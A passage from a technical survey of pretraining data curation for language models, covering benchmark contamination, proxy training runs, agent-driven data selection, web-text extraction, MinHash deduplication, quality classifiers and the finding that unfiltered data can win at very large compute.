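Loss on text that neither model has seen would be the simplest score, but it depends on where that text comes from. A model trained mostly on news will predict news better than one trained on textbooks, even if the textbooks are the better corpus.

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) selected documents from ClimbMix, a corpus that NVIDIA had already filtered, and measured loss on other ClimbMix documents. With a model of 125 million parameters, a filter adapted from DCLM gave a loss of 0.995 bits per byte, clearly worse than the 0.948 for random selection. Both methods scored 10.4 out of 100 on CORE. Random selection has a built-in advantage on this loss because it keeps the proportions of the pool that the test text came from. That advantage does not fully explain the filter's worse result, since with a model of 1.3 billion parameters the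 filter also scored lower on CORE, at 24.7 against 26.1 for random selection.

Benchmark questions avoid this bias, but their scores are noisy. Training the same model twice on the same corpus gives different results if the random starting values and the order of documents differ. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard deviation between such runs can reach two points of accuracy, even for models with a billion parameters. With noise of that size, a corpus that is really better by one point will still lose about 36% of the time with one run per corpus, and about 27% of the time with three.

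Some tests are much better than others at separating corpora. For each test, *Signal and Noise* (2025) divides the spread of scores across corpora by the variation in a model's score near the end of training. The higher this ratio is for small models, the more often their ranking of corpora on that test matches that of larger models (a correlation of 0.79).

### Leaked test questions

A corpus can also produce high benchmark scores because it contains the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Web pages reproduce benchmark questions, often with the answers, and a model trained on them may score higher without being any better at the task.

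The usual check looks for runs of 13 consecutive words that appear in both the test and the training data. It became common after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, where a bug meant that the developers removed only some of the overlaps they had detected. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. Convert all the test text to lower case, split it into words and drop very common ones such as "the".
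2. List every run of 13 words in what remains.
3. Delete runs that are only exam instructions or other stock phrases, and runs that also occur in the benchmark's own training questions.
4. Scan the corpus for the runs that are left.

The effect of removing matches varies widely. Li and colleagues used a related method to remove text matching two popular tests from DCLM's best corpus, then retrained the model. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), removing overlapping rows and retraining reduced a new filter's advantage over random selection from 4.13 points to 3.40. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a much worse case, in which 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-word run with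 the training pool. Dropping those questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. The developers had not checked the source of these questions at first because they assumed it was used only for testing.

Matching words also produces false alarms. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) gives the example of different multiple-choice questions that list the same answer options. More seriously, the check misses paraphrases. In the same paper, models trained on reworded test questions reached GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks. Results from different checks are also hard to compare because developers use different run lengths and clean the text differently, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out.

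Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the 13-word rule misses. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items with the same content as a test question but different wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The rule removes 0.10% of the MBPP matches and 6.09% of the CodeForces matches.

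Some of these matches are arguably not leaks. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any good collection of code will contain such a function. But the team also fine-tuned models on data in which 4 items in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate, were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on other MuSR questions, which had no duplicates in the data. In experiments with more duplicates, the gains mostly did not carry over to related tests. A corpus could therefore win a comparison on one benchmark partly because it contains more questions of that benchmark's type, so a gain across several unrelated tests is better evidence.

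### From small runs to large models

Developers cannot train a full-size model on every candidate corpus, so they use proxy runs, which are small training runs that predict how a data choice will work at full size. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several model sizes. The correlation with scores from models of about 7 billion parameters was 0.84 for models with 412 million parameters and 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion. However, a high correlation is easier to get when some of the methods are much worse than others, and developers usually have to choose between good ones.

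DataDecide directly tests how well small training runs predict which corpus will produce the better large model. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced the better model at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters. Results at 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the number of training tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters, each of these runs used only about 2% as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter run. Many of the wrong choices were probably between corpora that performed almost equally well, so they would matter little to a developer.

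The team also tried eight versions of a more elaborate method, and none gave better decisions than ranking corpora at a single model size with the same amount of computing. Some developers use this method, in which they train several small models on each corpus, fit a curve to their scores and extend it to the target size. In principle, it can predict that one corpus will overtake another, which a ranking at a single size cannot do.

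Scoring models by the probability they gave the right answer, instead of by accuracy, helped more. A small model may raise that probability from 5% to 10% and still choose a wrong answer, so its accuracy stays the same. With the new score, the team could predict the better corpus more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the compute needed to train the target model. It did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics tests. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) proposes another substitute for accuracy, for ranking corpora by reasoning performance using models with under 100 million parameters.

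Rankings can still reverse between model sizes. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model did better when training repeated a set of Wikipedia-derived text 36 times rather than 24, while an 80-million-parameter model did better with 24.

The fixed recipe can itself distort the comparison. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared DCLM's corpus with a version from which they had removed more duplicates. The original did better at one common learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. In practice, developers tune such settings for the corpus they have chosen, so a comparison at one setting can pick the wrong corpus. The effect of a single step shows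 why:

change in test loss ≈ −η × alignment + ½η² × curvature

η is the learning rate. Alignment measures how well a training step on the dataset points towards lower test loss, and curvature measures how sharply the loss curves upward along that step. If dataset A has an alignment of 3 and a curvature of 20, and dataset B has an alignment of 2 and a curvature of 4, then at a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.029 and B by 0.020. At 0.2, A lowers it by 0.20 and B by 0.32, so the ranking reverses.

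The team proposes training the small models at a very low learning rate, where alignment dominates. Across 23 ways of preparing data, the ranking from a small model trained this way correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a tuned billion-parameter model. The proof covers only a simplified kind of network. Li and colleagues had found that improvements in data were largely independent of training settings. Both results can be true if settings mainly affect the ranking of datasets that perform similarly.

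Even a correct ranking may matter less as training gets longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish data choices that raise the best performance a model can reach from those that only get it there sooner. If the uncurated data already match the target (the text the model is meant to predict), no selection from them can improve on the result of unlimited training, and any early advantage shrinks. In one test where the target closely matched the uncurated mixture, five methods for choosing proportions gave average perplexities (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss) of 19.66 to 20.17, compared with 19.71 for equal proportions. Selection produced lasting gains when the target differed from the training data, as it usually does when a developer starts with raw web text and wants a model that answers exam questions. Reaching the same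 result sooner is also valuable when training is expensive.

### Data and model progress compared

The same kind of experiment can also estimate how much past progress came from data and how much from models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public corpus that represented the state of open research. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in architecture, optimiser and training settings. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a trained classifier.

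Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and corpora, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model and repeating runs with different seeds. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of by loss, because loss would favor models trained on corpora similar to the test text.

At the largest compute budget, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, meaning that a model trained on the newest corpus needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the score that the oldest corpus gave. Better model recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient. Because efficiency gains multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where data account for about 65% of the total gain. The simple ratio of the two gains, 3.24, overstates the share due to data.

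Progress in corpora and progress in recipes were also largely independent. A formula that adds one number for the corpus and one for the recipe explains 88% of the variance in scores. If new recipes had worked only with new data, this formula would have fitted badly. The remaining 12% includes chance differences between runs and any interaction between corpus and recipe.

Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not hold for large models. They argue that the main value of model research was to make large amounts of computing usable at all. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and calculations become too slow. Much of the research went into solving these problems, which barely affect small models. Patel and Han's largest runs used half the computing of DCLM's smallest size, so this benefit could hardly appear in their results.

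Better data may also help small models more. A small model has little capacity, and poor text wastes some of it, while a large model may be able to learn from the good text despite the poor. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than training once on a larger, slightly worse collection. The biggest developers train on up to 100 times more text than would be optimal for the training budget alone, because this makes the finished model cheaper to run. The study also leaves out synthetic data and everything after pretraining.

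Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, trained 3-billion-parameter models with about 900 times as much computing, and their results support some of this caution. The model trained on Ultra-FineWeb, the newest corpus in Patel and Han's series, averaged 36.3 on 18 tests, six points below the model trained on DCLM's older corpus. Much of the gap came from a few tests with short written answers, such as a trivia quiz on which the Ultra-FineWeb model scored 0.4%. The measured size of a data improvement therefore depends a good deal on which tests are used. Patel and Han's result is good evidence that better data drove most of the efficiency gains in small open models, but much weaker evidence about the largest models.

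### Agents that run the experiments

Because a data experiment produces a number, an AI agent can run the whole loop of proposing, testing and revising a dataset. In AutoData, the agent writes programs that select documents. These programs can use features such as a document's length, repetitiveness, topic and format, and how well a small language model predicts its text. Each program selects 2.6% of ClimbMix, a proxy model trains on a sample of that selection for about ten minutes, and the agent uses the proxy model's score to write the next program. Each search ran for 200 steps. The best program for lowering loss picks a third of its documents at random. It picks the rest by repeatedly comparing three documents and choosing one by a score with some random noise added.

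The gains were tiny. At 125 million parameters, loss was 0.9475 with this program and 0.9484 with random selection, and the program's advantage had disappeared by 897 million. A program from a separate search that used CORE as feedback had a higher loss than random selection at 125 million parameters but the lowest loss at 537 and 897 million. At 1.3 billion, it too had no advantage. Neither program's gains on CORE were statistically significant. ClimbMix had already been filtered, which left less to gain, but a search guided by a proxy model did not find the programs that worked best at larger sizes.

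Mi and colleagues built DataEvolve, a system that searches for effective written instructions for cleaning text. It runs 30 rounds for each of eight categories of academic web text, such as medicine and mathematics. One language model lists the faults in sample documents, another writes instructions, a third cleans 500 documents, and a fourth rates 50 of the cleaned documents from 1 to 10. The search involves no training. The resulting instructions mostly remove menus, advertisements and broken formatting while preserving equations, drug names and code.

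A model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 on the 18 tests, compared with 40.2 for the uncleaned text. Instructions that the judge had rated lower led to an average of 41.2, so its ratings were of some use in predicting training value. But four multiple-choice tests account for nearly nine-tenths of the gain over uncleaned text. The model trained on uncleaned text scored close to chance on all four, so part of the improvement may come from learning to handle the question format. The cleaned text did worse on some tests of everyday language, perhaps because cleaning had removed informal writing. It also beat DCLM's corpus by 1.7 points, but the team concedes that comparing purely academic text with general web text may be unfair. The team did not remove test questions from the data.

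In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested general coding agents on a similar loop. The agents had ten attempts to choose 10,000 examples from 665,000 for fine-tuning a model that answers questions about images. The best agent's sessions reached an average score of 33.7, compared with 33.3 for the better of two published selection methods and 37.1 for training on all 665,000 examples. The agents mostly adjusted the proportions of sources or the length of answers and seldom tried a new kind of method. They did better when the instructions required them to adapt a published method in each round.

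All these searches risk overfitting to the score that guides them, partly through luck. In the image experiment, ten random selections averaged 31.9, but the best scored 32.5, so keeping the best of ten attempts added 0.6 points. Kang and colleagues allow for this by comparing agents with the best random run. Repeating a run with fresh seeds also exposes lucky results, but it does not help if the proxy is wrong. An agent may find data that suit a small model, a particular judge or a familiar set of tests, and more search will make this worse. The safest check is to train a larger model on the data and use tests that the agent never saw during the search. Even this check is imperfect, because Mi and colleagues note that differences between cleaning methods may emerge only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and that earlier rankings can reverse.

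### What a training run cannot show

Test scores don't show where data came from or whether anyone agreed to its use. Gadre and colleagues blurred the faces in DataComp's pictures to protect privacy and found little effect on the model's performance, so a developer who looked only at scores would have seen no reason to blur them. Scores also reveal only the gaps and errors that the tests cover. A model trained on a corpus with almost no Bangla text can still do very well on English tests.

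In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed documenting every dataset with a datasheet, like the ones that come with electronic components. The creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains and leaves out, how they collected and labelled it, whether the people in it consented, and who will correct mistakes. But a datasheet's reliability depends on its author, who may not know the history of material copied from elsewhere.

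A provenance audit tries to trace each dataset back to its sources and their licences. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of them. Even a correct licence doesn't fully establish consent, because the person who releases a dataset may not own the text in it.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The official template covers the main public datasets, the most heavily used web domains, and whether the developer used customers' data or synthetic data. It does not require a list of individual works, so a writer may learn that a developer collected pages from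 a certain site but not whether a particular article was among them. An outsider also could not use the summary to search for leaked test questions or wrong labels.

Voluntary disclosure was poor before the rule. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that published details of training sets were becoming rarer. The developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose models anyone can download, had kept their data private and described it only in broad terms, if at all. This suggests why legislators wanted a rule, but it doesn't show how well developers now follow it.

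Releasing a dataset in full allows much stronger checks than publishing a summary of it. The Olmo team publishes its data, so Spiesberger and colleagues were able to search it. They found at least 49.5% of the questions from ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, word for word in a set used for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team had been reporting its models' scores on that test, and has since corrected the error.

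## Extracting, deduplicating and filtering web text

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, and developers discard nearly all of what they collect. They usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots dating back to 2007. It stores pages as HTML, the code browsers use to display them, so an article's text is mixed with menus, advertisements and cookie notices. Developers extract the text, keep the languages they want, remove pages that break simple rules, delete copies and score the rest with a classifier trained on examples of "good" text.

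Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trace this procedure through earlier public corpora. Four English corpora, including their own, account for much of its development:

| Corpus | Tokens | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| C4, from one 2019 crawl | 172 billion | Simple rules, such as dropping lines without final punctuation and pages with placeholder text, a curly bracket or a word from a blocklist |
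| RefinedWeb (2023) | 500 billion | Better text extraction, rules against repetition, and removal of both exact and near copies |
| FineWeb (2024) | 15 trillion | 96 crawls, with a training experiment to test each step |
| DCLM (2024) | 3.8 trillion | A classifier that favours text resembling good answers to questions |

### From HTML to text

Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version of each page, which C4 used. Penedo and colleagues found that this version kept too much clutter, such as menus. They trained one model on it and another on text they extracted from the HTML with the program Trafilatura, and the second model scored clearly higher.

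Most large open corpora use extractors with hand-written rules. One, jusText, splits a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, share of links and number of common words. Resiliparse applies simple rules to the HTML tags and is built for speed. Trafilatura uses more elaborate rules to try to preserve lists and tables. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compared Trafilatura and Resiliparse on the same files. Trafilatura took 47.3 hours and produced 35.5 billion English tokens, while Resiliparse took 6.6 hours and produced 54.6 billion. But a small model trained on Trafilatura's text scored 43.3, compared with 40.9 for one trained on Resiliparse's.

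*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the three extractors it compared consistently led to the best scores on standard tests once the text had been filtered. But 61% of the pages that survived DCLM's filters did so under only one extractor. The filters are applied only to the extracted text, so a menu that one extractor leaves in can cause them to reject a good page. Pooling the surviving pages from all three extractors raised the yield from 193 billion tokens to 283 billion without lowering scores. With slightly looser filtering, the gain reached 71%, or 58% after the team removed the duplicates that pooling had reintroduced.

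Standard tests also don't show what happens to tables. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for Trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText, which generally deletes tables.

### Language and surface rules

The next program predicts each page's language. FineWeb uses fastText, a small, fast text classifier, and keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English.

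Rules then remove text that does not look like prose. A repetition rule splits a page into lines, paragraphs or short runs of words and drops the page if too many of them are duplicates. A stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight, such as "the", "of" and "with". Most English paragraphs pass easily, while a list of product codes fails.

Such rules also delete good text. In Penedo and colleagues' tests, C4's most useful rule was its requirement that lines end in punctuation, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. To find rules that removed less text, they measured more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl and set thresholds where the two differed. The three most helpful rules drop a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines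 are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

Filters can also keep more text by deleting only the bad lines of a page. With standard page-level rules, Gowtham and colleagues kept 23.4 billion tokens, and a small model trained on them scored 44.2. When they applied several of the rules to individual lines instead and added new ones, they kept 27.2 billion tokens and the score rose to 45.5.

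Neither kind of rule checks whether a page makes sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. Two of the crawls used to build FineWeb had captured 36 of these pages, and one page reached the finished corpus. It contained phrases about the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language classifier had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page among hundreds of millions is harmless, but it shows that fluent nonsense can pass the filters.

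### Finding near copies with MinHash

Exact copies are easy to find, but many copies on the web differ slightly, for example by a new headline or date. MinHash is a method for finding them cheaply. It measures the similarity s of two documents by their runs of consecutive words:

s = (number of runs that appear in both) / (number of runs that appear in either)

FineWeb compares documents by their runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle of an article alters five runs, so about 29 scattered changes in a 1,000-word article reduce its similarity to the original to about 0.75.

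Comparing every pair directly is impossible, since a billion documents make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. MinHash instead gives each document a short numerical signature. It relies on hash functions, which turn any piece of text into a fixed but effectively random number:

1. Apply a hash function to every run in the document and keep only the smallest result.
2. Repeat with other hash functions. FineWeb uses 112, so each document ends up with 112 numbers.
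3. Divide the numbers into b groups of r. FineWeb uses 14 groups of eight.
4. Call two documents duplicates if all the numbers in at least one group agree.

For any one hash function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly s. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their distinct runs, and the two results agree only if that run appears in both. A whole group therefore agrees with probability s^r, and at least one of the b groups agrees with probability

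1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With r = 8 and b = 14, this gives:

| Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.60 | 21% |
| 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.90 | more than 99.9% |

The grouping makes the chance of a match rise steeply around the developer's target similarity. It also saves work, because a computer can sort the documents by the numbers in each group and look only for identical entries. FineWeb then puts linked documents in one cluster, even if some pairs do not match directly, and keeps one document from each cluster at random.

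Removing more copies does not always improve the data. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all 96 crawls, deleting a page if any newer crawl contained a copy. This reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but the resulting model was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. They then took a crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth of its text that had survived and another on text that had been deleted. The model trained on deleted text performed better, and the surviving text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online and reappear in later crawls, while much of the junk appears only once.

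Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on this data matched one trained on RefinedWeb. A page that has been online for years appears in several crawls, so this method keeps several copies of it and in effect gives it more weight.

### Memorisation and loss

A model that sees a passage many times may learn to recite it, which is a problem if the passage is private or under copyright. In the best-known study, by Katherine Lee and colleagues, a model reproduced its training text word for word about a tenth as often after duplicates were removed, according to the textbook chapter *Pretraining data curation*. Removing them shrank the dataset by at most 19%.

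Duplicates can also make a model worse at predicting new text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on data in which 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a pool of repeated documents. They kept those shares fixed and varied the number of repeats, so more repeats meant a smaller pool.

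Intermediate numbers of repeats did the most damage. A large pool repeated a few times is almost as good as new text, and a tiny pool repeated thousands of times probably takes little capacity to memorise. The largest model did worst when a pool of 4.5 million tokens was repeated about 155 times. Its loss then matched that of a model trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. If the copies had merely taught it nothing, it should have matched a run with about 90% of the compute, so they did active harm. The smallest model did worst at about 1,400 repeats, so larger models were sensitive to fewer copies. The 67% figure depends on a curve fitted to only six models, so the exact size of the damage is less certain than the peak itself.

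### Classifiers for "good" text

Rules and deduplication leave many pages that are grammatical and unique but of little use for training a model. Developers remove these with a quality classifier trained to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages. GPT-3's developers used Wikipedia, books and web pages recommended on Reddit as the good examples. According to Gowtham and colleagues, the good examples for DCLM's classifier came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

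Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu, a stricter version of FineWeb, by having the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then training a much smaller model to predict the ratings. They kept only pages with a predicted rating of at least 3, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

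Filtering with a classifier changes a corpus's topics as well as its quality. FineWeb-Edu has more history and education than FineWeb and less business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on it was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse at predicting Reddit and other ordinary web text. That weakness is a drawback for a chatbot that talks to the public, and exam questions do not measure it.

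Gowtham and colleagues added the stages of the FLUX pipeline one at a time and trained a small model after each. The models' benchmark scores were 41.2 with extraction alone, 42.4 after the rules, 45.5 after deduplication and 48.2 after the classifiers. Part of the last gain may have come from selecting text similar to the test questions, because one of the two classifiers favoured documents that resembled the practice questions of nine benchmarks, and the scores were based on the same kind of benchmark.

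The need for speed restricts how sophisticated a classifier can be. FastText took 30 minutes to process 100 billion tokens, while a language model with 110 million parameters took 21.5 hours. Developers can use a cascade, in which fast models discard the obvious junk and larger ones judge the rest. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes a three-stage cascade that ends by running a model with 8 billion parameters on selected parts of the data.

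A web page that looks good may not improve a model trained on it. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single training step on a sample of computer code improved a model's predictions on programming tasks. The most helpful samples differed substantially from those that common quality filters chose, and they varied from task to task.

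### How much text survives

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured the losses by applying DCLM's filters to a random sample of Common Crawl text. They ran three of the rules separately, so those figures overlap:

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule only | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule only | 50.4% |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
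| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% |

Some of this loss is deliberate, since much of the discarded text is not in English. But the discarded 98% might still be useful to a developer with enough computing power to train on far more text than the filters leave, a possibility that Mohri and colleagues set out to test.

### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues looked for the lowest loss that each dataset could produce at any model size and length of training, instead of giving every dataset the same computing budget. They drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often repeating the same text many times. They averaged the loss over English C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of model-written texts.

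One experiment compared training on an unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens with training on five filtered versions of it. With small computing budgets, the unfiltered pool was the worst choice. The smallest model never did as well on it as on the more lightly filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. The best result, a loss of 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool.

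The team then deliberately added two kinds of junk to the data: random strings from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 words, and additional web pages with their words in random order. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the random strings hurt less, and most of the pools with shuffled pages did better than the original pool after about 11 billion training tokens. This held even with several times as much shuffled text as normal text, though not yet with eight times as much, the largest amount. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" together, so a model can learn that they are related. The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, where a model cannot yet tell whether the text is shuffled.

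Mohri and colleagues suggest, as Patel and Han do, that a large model can learn from good text despite the bad. The team expects real harm only from text that gives wrong answers in a convincing form. In a simple mathematical model, the effect of a filter on the loss for a question is

reduction in loss = −ln [ p + (1 − p) × k ]

Here p is the share of relevant training text that gives the right answer, and k is the fraction of wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right text that it keeps. If p is 0.5 and the filter keeps wrong text at half the rate of right text (k = 0.5), the loss falls by 0.29. If p is 0.9, the same filter lowers the loss by only 0.05. A harsh filter that keeps 1% of the right text and 2% of the wrong text (k = 2) raises the loss.

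To estimate how common wrong text is, the team had GPT-5 mini check web pages that matched questions from MMLU. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. This puts p, the share of these pages that are correct, at about 0.94, and even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.07. The check was small and covered academic subjects, where people have little reason to publish falsehoods, so the share could be very different for health advice or politics.

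### From small pools to the whole crawl

Models needed much more training on larger pools before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. For the billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three through the 2-billion-token pool and ten through the 10-billion-token pool. For an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook filtered text on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

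From these crossing points, Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text on DCLM's whole pool of 240 trillion tokens. They assumed 600 training tokens per parameter in one estimate and four passes through the data in the other, and both estimates were about 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest pretraining runs as of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

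The two estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because they describe very different models. By the usual formula for compute, 10³⁰ operations at 600 tokens per parameter means about 17 trillion parameters and about 40 passes through the pool. With the same compute, four passes would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The billion-parameter model's crossing on the largest pool took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the projection extends to more than a billion times that compute. Some of the crossing points behind the projection were themselves projected from runs that stopped too early. The projection also applies only to the RefinedWeb rules, since the team did not repeat the comparison with DCLM's classifier on larger pools.

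The small-scale result is much stronger. With a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered pool gave better results even when the team raised the amount of text left by DCLM's filter in the smallest pool from about 14 million tokens to 100 million. The original 14 million were fewer than the smallest model has parameters, so models had to repeat them a great many times, which could have put the filter at a disadvantage. Two of the three test collections were also filtered text, which should have favoured the filters.

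Developers want more from a model than low loss. Three easy benchmarks showed roughly the same trends as loss but were noisy, and no model went through post-training, so the experiments cannot show whether a model trained on unfiltered text would be more abusive or more willing to help with dangerous requests. Mohri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues, which found that a quality classifier may improve benchmark scores without improving loss on "high-quality" text. A comparison based on loss could miss that benefit.

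The result also provides little evidence about deduplication, because a small random sample of the web contains few duplicates, while the whole crawl contains many. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that duplicates harmed larger models more, at least up to 344 million parameters, so a developer who stopped filtering for quality would still have good reason to remove duplicates.

### Matching the filter to the budget

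Filtering clearly helps at ordinary training scales, and a looser filter can hurt when text is not scarce. In one set of runs, Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 276 billion tokens. Keeping the top 11% of pages by classifier score left 386 billion tokens, more than each run needed. Keeping the top 18% left 650 billion, but the MMLU score fell from 52.9 to 47.4.

How strictly to filter depends on the length of the training run. Su, Kong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC* that strict classifiers remove about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for a run of 15 trillion tokens, as used for Llama 3.1. They therefore provide both a strict version of their corpus and a full one. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of the strict version beat one trained on DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU. The full version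 only matched DCLM on that test, but it has four times as many unique tokens of real text, plus 1.9 trillion model-generated tokens. After 15 trillion tokens, a model trained with the full version beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU, but by only half a point on average over ten tests.

Two earlier studies cited by Mohri and colleagues fit this pattern. Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that the best filter for models trained on images and text became less strict as the computing budget grew. Fang and colleagues (2025) found that when compute was limited, repeating good data could work better than using more data of lower quality.

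A developer can also vary how often it samples documents of different quality instead of setting a single cut-off. Marin, an open project to train language models, sorts its documents into five quality bands and 40 topics and sets a sampling rate for each combination. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, explains that lower-quality documents are still useful because much of the input a model receives in use will be messy.

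### Generative curation

All these filters trade off quality against quantity because they run after text extraction and mostly keep or discard whole pages. They may therefore discard a useful explanation along with the menus and advertisements around it, and they can leave clutter in the pages they keep.

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) replaced both steps with a language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training text, and either turns the page into such text or discards it. From the same pool of pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Training on the new text lowered the loss of models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters by up to 12.9%, measured in bits per byte, which does not depend on how the text is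 split into tokens.

Running a large model on every web page would take a lot of compute, so Liang trained a cascade of fastText and two small neural networks to imitate it. The cascade's decision to keep or discard a page matched the large model's in 94.6% of cases. The cascade also lowered the best loss by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger model sizes. Liang used it to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens. *ReScraper* (2026) takes a similar approach, with one model that extracts and cleans a page in a single step.

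The method eases the tradeoff between quality and quantity because it can keep the good part of a bad page. Nemotron-CC is a harder baseline to beat than DCLM, since the same figures imply that it already gets about ten times as many tokens from the pool. Generative curation mainly lowers the loss without giving up that quantity. A model that turns HTML into text can also introduce mistakes or make different writers sound alike, and the average loss may not reveal either problem.

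Better extraction may also weaken the case for abandoning filters. Mohri and colleagues note that adding synthetic text may raise the budget at which unfiltered data outperforms filtered data, because it adds useful tokens to the filtered dataset. Generative curation should have the same effect, because the text it discards contains less of value.

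## Choosing proportions and repeating data

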